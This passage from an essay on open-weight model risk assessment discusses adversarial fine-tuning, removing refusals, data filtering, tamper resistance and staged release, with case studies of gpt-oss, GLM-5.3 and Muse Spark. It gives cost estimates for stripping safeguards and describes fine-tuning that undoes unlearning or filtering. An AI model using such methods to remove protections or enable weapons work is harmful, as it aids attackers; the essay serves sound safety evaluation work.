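A low refusal rate is convenient for testers, though. If a model refuses nothing, its score as shipped is close to what a helpful-only version would score, provided its answers are genuine attempts. GLM-5.2's results on ExploitBench and the original gpt-oss's results on OpenAI's hacking tests can be read this way. In both cases, anti-refusal training would have done little to raise the score.

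How much the model would gain from training in the dangerous domain remains unknown. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for hacking gained very little. GLM-5.3 may have gained much more. According to Axios, Z.ai trained it on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. In Z.ai's own tests, it trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. Two months earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored little more than half as much as Opus 4.8 in CAISI's version of the test.

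The two GLM models may differ in many other ways, and Z.ai has more resources than most attackers, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the practice. Still, an attacker in OpenAI's threat model would try this kind of practice. Neither a refusal test of GLM-5.2 nor a score from the unmodified model could have predicted the result.

GLM-5.3 also complicates as-shipped evaluation, because a test of the shipped model includes the effect of any cyber training the developer did to help defenders. If that training was extensive, an attacker might have little left to add. As-shipped scores are closest to the worst case when the developer has trained the model in the relevant skill and the model doesn't refuse, and furthest from it when the model refuses nearly everything and has had little training in the field.

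### Reasons for not running the test

Cost is one fair reason for a small developer to leave out adversarial fine-tuning. A test at the low end of OpenAI's assumed budget would use $1 million of compute, about two and a half times what the training run for gpt-oss-20b would cost at the October 2025 rental price. Few developers would spend more on attacking a small model than on training it.

OpenAI avoided the expense of fine-tuning both gpt-oss models by fine-tuning only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable one. If the larger model stays below a threshold after fine-tuning, the smaller one very probably would too, as long as the two had similar training data. Other developers could likewise test only the strongest open model in each family.

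A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to remove its refusals and run existing biology and hacking tests on the result, so cost is a poor reason to skip this part of the test. Outside researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 for less than $500. In biology, removing refusals accounted for most of the rise in gpt-oss's score on the openly harmful questions. Fine-tuning the comparison models costs more, and even Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every one of them.

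A company that reports only the model as shipped has a better excuse for skipping adversarial fine-tuning if it lacks expertise in biology than if it lacks expertise in machine learning. A company that has trained a reasoning model has the engineers and software for reinforcement learning, but it may lack virologists who can write training questions, or secure ways to handle their work. Wallace and colleagues write that data for frontier capabilities needs careful curation by domain experts, and they had little earlier work to guide them.

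Later developers had more resources. OpenAI had published an outline of its method, and Dombrowski and colleagues had released software for comparing models with and without safeguards. A developer without its own biologists could hire an outside group, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. Government institutes could also help. CAISI, for example, already had GLM-5.2 running on its own servers, but it did not test any version with the refusals removed. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only misuse through prompting.

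Another possible reason is that the model is well behind the frontier. This is persuasive for a model that scores close to guessing on every relevant test, even with its refusals removed. It is less persuasive for the leading open models, because a model can trail an advancing frontier and still be dangerous. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Four months earlier, OpenAI was treating gpt-5-thinking as High in biology as a precaution. General capability isn't the same as skill in dangerous biology, so the comparison doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is at High, but it does mean that trailing the best hosted models by six months is no evidence that a model is below High.

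A model that is further behind also has more to learn from stronger ones. In the main experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers closed about 39% of the gap between the two models. Suppose that the same share applied to a test with an indicative threshold of 50:

| Stronger model's score | Open model at 20 rises to | Open model at 30 rises to | Open model at 40 rises to | Lowest starting score that reaches 50 |
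|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 39.5 | 45.6 | 51.7 | about 37 |
| 90 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 59.5 | about 24 |

An open model that starts at 30 stays below the threshold when the best hosted model scores 70, but the same weights can pass the threshold once a hosted model scores 90. The safety margin the developer needs doubles from about 13 points to about 26. The 39% comes from one model and a set of chemistry tasks, so the exact figures mean little. But a developer that relies on its distance from the frontier should worry that the margin it needs grows as hosted models improve.

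Wallace and colleagues also expected the absolute risk to grow, warning that even small open models may reach High if capabilities keep improving at a similar pace. Small size alone doesn't show that a model such as Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is safe. It may be a good reason, though, to start with the helpful-only test, which takes fewer resources, and go further only if the scores are close to a threshold.

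The developer may also argue that similar models are already available, as *Beam Model Technical Report* does. If this is true, one more release adds little risk. But the argument can become circular when no developer has tested its model with adversarial fine-tuning. One developer justifies its release by citing a second model, whose developer had cited a third, and none of them has measured what an attacker could make any of the three do. Models with similar scores as shipped may respond very differently to fine-tuning.

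At least one model in such a comparison needs a proper worst-case test, and the developer then has to fine-tune its own model to compare with it. Comparing a new model as shipped with the fine-tuned gpt-oss would understate the new model's relative danger.

Finally, a developer can point to the real benefits of openness. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that its capabilities can help defenders secure their systems. These benefits are a reason to publish a model whose risks are acceptable, but they don't show whether the risks are acceptable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which credits open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research, argues that rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, should determine how open a release is.

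The benefits of open-weight models would count against testing only if testing kept useful models from being released. A requirement to match OpenAI's effort could do that to a university group that can't afford the full procedure. It seems unlikely to stop Meta, Google or Nvidia, which could afford the test many times over.

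## Deciding on release and keeping the claim current

Besides estimating the worst case, a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to settle how much risk it will accept and which form of release fits that risk. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for making this decision. Tse and colleagues propose a standard in a framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it knows the practical difficulties but also benefits from rules that let such releases go ahead.

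### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to their risk:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for altered versions of it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that host the model take protective measures | Releases in stages, admits only vetted researchers or approved uses, or offers the model from its own servers while it evaluates a release of the weights |
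| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Refusal rates can't show that a model is in the green zone, because the zone's definition covers fine-tuned versions of the model. Tse and colleagues therefore treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release.

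The zones have no numerical boundaries. Developers are meant to weigh what the model makes possible, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be green in a country where DNA suppliers screen their orders and yellow in one where they don't. This is sensible, but two developers could put the same test results in different zones without breaking the rules.

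The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights because the developer can't check users or requests after publication. The developer can choose when to publish and to whom, but can control little else. Even if downloads are limited to approved researchers, a single leaked copy would turn the limited release into a full one.

### gpt-oss and full release

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, then published the weights in full. Its finding that the fine-tuned versions were below High corresponds roughly to the green zone. If OpenAI had been as cautious as it was with ChatGPT agent, the biology result might have fallen in the yellow zone.

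In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI relied on a moving target and its own internal framework, without external oversight. The last point is partly fair, because outside reviewers improved the method but could not stop the release. Özcan and colleagues also note that hundreds of versions without refusals soon appeared. This doesn't count against the decision, because OpenAI had assumed that people would make such versions and had tested one.

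A staged release would have given outside teams time to try to beat OpenAI's estimate while the company could still act on the result, though it would not have changed what an attacker could eventually do with gpt-oss.

### GLM-5.3 and staged release

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more slowly. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited dual-use risks, meaning the same skills can serve attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its own servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

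Z.ai could have stopped before the last stage, and defenders had some time with the model before everyone else. But GLM-5.3 is now as hard to recall as gpt-oss. Whether the stages reduced the risk depends largely on whether a bad result would have stopped publication, and Tse and colleagues don't describe a result that would have. They also don't mention adversarial fine-tuning in their account of the release, although they call it necessary elsewhere in the framework. Three of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, so the account is partly the company's description of its own conduct.

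### The first Muse Spark and closed weights

Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* places the model, before safeguards, in the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack.

Meta's statements don't establish that these tests kept the weights closed. In its account of the launch decision, Meta cites the results as its reason for adding safeguards. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says only that the same standards apply to open and closed releases. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports a more general explanation from Meta's Alexandr Wang, who said the company usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for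 security and performance reasons.

Meta's rules would have made an open release difficult in any case. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta may deploy a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Muse Spark's safeguards were refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of users' behaviour over time, none of which would restrain an attacker with a downloaded copy.

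Meta reached its high-risk judgement without adversarial fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The omission doesn't weaken that judgement, because adversarial fine-tuning could only strengthen the case against releasing a model that already looks too dangerous. A developer that wants to publish the weights needs to run this test before release.

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a related model, Muse Spark Open. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the news site SiliconANGLE, reports that the model builds on Muse Spark 1.2, which is newer than the version Meta had kept closed. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open model extra safety training and says the model passed release criteria derived from its scaling framework. According to the Free Press Journal's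 *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*, this training should make the model harder to misuse when people run it without other guardrails.

The extra training may well help with unmodified copies. To assess the worst case, Meta would have to show how much of the training's effect survives fine-tuning and what the model can do once that effect is gone. If version 1.2 was also high-risk before safeguards, Meta would have to explain how the risk fell far enough without the monitoring that protected the hosted version.

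### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to lower the worst case instead of restricting access. One way is to remove dangerous material from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues.

They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents likely to teach a model about biological threats. Because they controlled the training, they could attribute differences between the models to the filtering, which OpenAI couldn't do when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini. They then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker would, on up to 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text about biological threats.

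O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues put the filtering at less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

How strong an attacker did the filtered models resist? Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, and an H100 can perform perhaps 400 trillion useful calculations a second. On those assumptions:

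- 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = about 12 billion billion calculations
- 12 billion billion ÷ 400 trillion = about 31,000 seconds, or just under 9 hours
- 9 hours × $1.70 = about $15

The smallest budget in OpenAI's threat model would pay for more than 60,000 such attacks, but an attacker might run out of suitable text first, because 300 million tokens is more than 2,000 long books. The study is therefore good evidence that filtering stops a hobbyist, and weaker evidence that it stops a well-funded team with its own biologists.

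*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result from a later experiment on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a version with 7 billion parameters on a small set of related viruses, and it generalised to the kind that had been left out. This took less than an hour on one H100, or under $2 at the same rental price. They also found signs that the model had contained some of the knowledge before fine-tuning.

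Both results can be right. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it removes a whole field than a niche topic. A model already trained on a great deal of information about viruses has little left to learn about one more group of them. The Evo 2 tests also measured how well the model predicted viral sequences and their properties, which differs considerably from helping a novice make a weapon.

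Filtering is a less promising defence in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering mistakes are also hard to correct, because the developer may find out only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through. And filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it finds through a browser.

Tse and colleagues correctly argue that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, but an attacker can still try to teach it. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore include the material it filtered out in its adversarial fine-tuning, which Wallace and colleagues did not do for gpt-oss.

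### Safeguards trained into the weights

A developer can also try to improve tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Ideally, removing the safeguard would cost nearly as much as training the model again.

Existing methods fall well short of this. In the research Tse and colleagues review, a few steps of fine-tuning often undid them. Some of the best unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. So few unrelated examples can't have retaught the models the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This agrees with experiments by Che and colleagues, in which a model that seemed to have forgotten hazardous biology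 recovered most of its score.

Tests of durability can mislead, because a safeguard that survives all five attacks a developer tries may still fail against a sixth. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes expensive. Reporting what an attack costs would therefore be more useful than calling a safeguard "tamper-resistant". If a safeguard raised the cost of removing refusals from $50 to $5,000, for example, it would stop many hobbyists but not OpenAI's simulated attacker. That attacker could also publish the altered model for the hobbyists to use.

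More recent work tries to avoid the problem by storing selected capabilities in separate parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the release. An attacker would then have no hidden knowledge to recover. Researchers have demonstrated this only in small models. Others are exploring encryption that would prevent people from running or modifying a model without authorisation, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a leading model.

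Until such methods improve, a developer can treat filtering as a reason to expect a lower worst case, but still has to measure it. The developer should assume that refusal training offers little or no protection against an attacker who has the weights.

### How a claim goes out of date

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss is below High becomes less certain as attackers' methods improve. Its claim that the model adds little to other open models has become easier to defend, because newer models have overtaken gpt-oss.

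A developer could estimate how long an absolute claim should last. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% and OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4%, which leaves a margin of 10.7 points. If better methods added an assumed 5 points a year, the margin would last a little over two years, until about autumn 2027. At 10 points a year, it would have run out by September 2026. Nobody has measured the rate for gpt-oss, and progress may come in jumps, but even a rough expiry date would help readers know when to stop relying on the claim.

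### How small additions build up

The baseline for a marginal claim also rises with each release. Suppose that 1,000 people worldwide could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2025, and that each new open-weight model raises that number by 10%.

| Open-weight releases since 2025 | People who could complete the task | Added by the latest release | Added since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
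| 4 | 1,464 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 2,144 | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 3,138 | 10% | 214% |

Together, the twelve releases have more than tripled the number of people who could do harm, but no single release is clearly the one to stop.

A fixed baseline shows the total. If developers had agreed in 2025 to stop before the number doubled, they would have stopped before the eighth release. That release would add 195 people where the first added 100, and it would cross the agreed limit, though its developer might reasonably complain that it adds no more in percentage terms than the first did.

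Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their release threshold. They don't say who should keep the running total. A single company has little reason to do so if its competitors don't, so a government institute that tests all developers' models would be better placed to do it.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models have clearly improved at cybersecurity since the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored just below o3. By mid-2026 the unmodified GLM-5.2 was close to Claude Opus 4.6 on at least some cyber tasks, and GLM-5.3 improved on it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the software-flaw test CyberGym, while Meta's report lists 66.6% for Opus 4.6 and 43.5% for Muse Spark. The companies may have used different set-ups, but the lead is large. Progress is uneven, however, as Kimi K3 failed to complete any of its browser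 attacks.

The evidence in biology is thinner and harder to interpret. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models, which it does not name, on tasks that could directly help someone acquire, make or use a weapon. These are the scores, in per cent, for Muse Spark and the best of the three:

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
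| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

An open model had therefore matched or beaten Muse Spark on two of the three tests by April 2026. Meta also based its high-risk judgement on many other tests, and its category differs from OpenAI's High. The scores don't prove that the open model would be high-risk, but they make it unsafe to assume that open models are still well below such a level.

Without adversarial fine-tuning, Muse Spark scored 55.7% on SecureBio's human pathogen test and 54.4% on its molecular biology test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 53.6% and 48.8%. If Muse Spark Open kept these abilities, people can now download a model that starts slightly above the level gpt-oss reached after fine-tuning, though differences in tools make the comparison approximate.

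Large models are also becoming easier to run. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b, but two Apple desktop computers can run it, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. This weakens the argument that only well-resourced groups could misuse the largest models, although fine-tuning one still takes far more equipment than running it.

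OpenAI's 2025 claim may still be true of gpt-oss, but it is no longer a guide to open-weight models in general. A developer that compares its new model with gpt-oss, o3 or DeepSeek R1 in late 2026 is using an outdated baseline.

### When to test again

Tse and colleagues ask developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in any of the following:

- the training data
- the training that follows pre-training
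- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent
- the way the developer releases it

Meta's practice shows how the last two work. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* accompanied an update that opened the model to outside developers and let it use tools. Meta had not fully assessed whether the first version could help skilled groups develop novel biological weapons, and had deferred that assessment until a future deployment called for it. In its framework, Meta also promises an updated report when it openly releases a previously closed model.

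All five triggers are things the developer does. None of them would ever apply to gpt-oss again, because OpenAI has finished with those weights, so the risk could rise for years without prompting a new test. A developer could close this gap by adding events that happen elsewhere:

- an outside team beats the developer's worst-case score
- a new scaffold greatly improves similar models
- a much stronger hosted model becomes available for attackers to learn from
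- the developer changes its view of the model it used as a reference, as OpenAI might with o3

New tests can't undo a release, but the developer can learn from them that its next model needs a wider safety margin, and the people who have to defend against the old model can learn of the danger. If a published model moves into the red zone, Tse and colleagues expect others to respond, such as the platforms that host copies and can check who downloads them.

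Responsibility for an altered model may also pass to whoever altered it. Tse and colleagues note that, under the European Union's code of practice, a company becomes the provider of a model once it makes changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could apply to METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result.

### Two claims rewritten

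OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss is often shortened to say that the model stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning. A version that readers could check, and would know when to stop relying on, might look like this:

> As of 5 August 2025, OpenAI judges gpt-oss-120b to be below High capability in biology and cybersecurity. The judgement covers fine-tuning by an expert attacker who has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and $1 million to $10 million to spend on compute, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI fine-tuned two near-final copies with its own training system and has not published how much compute it used. The biology copy had a web browser and almost never refused. It scored 71.5% on openly harmful questions, where experts scored about 20%, but 28.2% on ProtocolQA, where the median expert scored 42%, and 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench, where the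 indicative threshold is 36.4%. The cybersecurity copy had a browser and a terminal in a simple scaffold. It scored three percentage points below o3 on professional hacking challenges and solved none of five cyber ranges unaided. OpenAI has not published its thresholds for High and relied on a comparison with o3, which it had judged to be below High. In biology, the release may add slightly to the risk from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, none of which OpenAI fine-tuned. The tests did not cover further pre-training, advanced scaffolds, combinations with other models or fine-tuning for AI self-improvement.

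This paragraph contains only public information, so it gives attackers no new help. It also shows that two details are missing, the compute OpenAI used and its thresholds for High. Only OpenAI can supply them.

Now take an invented developer that writes: "Model C refuses 98% of dangerous biology requests and is safe to release." With the same details filled in, the claim becomes:

> As of 1 October 2026, the released version of Model C refused 98 of 100 openly harmful biology requests. The developer sent each request once, in English, with no jailbreak and no tools. The result applies to people who use the model unchanged and do not try to get round its refusals. The developer did not simulate an attacker who can alter the weights, so no attack budget applies. It did not test a helpful-only or adversarially fine-tuned version, set a capability threshold or compare Model C with other models.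 The result therefore gives no estimate of what Model C knows about biological weapons, what an attacker could turn it into or how much risk its release would add.

The revised claim omits the words "safe to release" because nothing in the test supports them. The developer's easiest next step would be to remove the model's refusals and ask it the same 100 questions again, this time with experts marking the answers.
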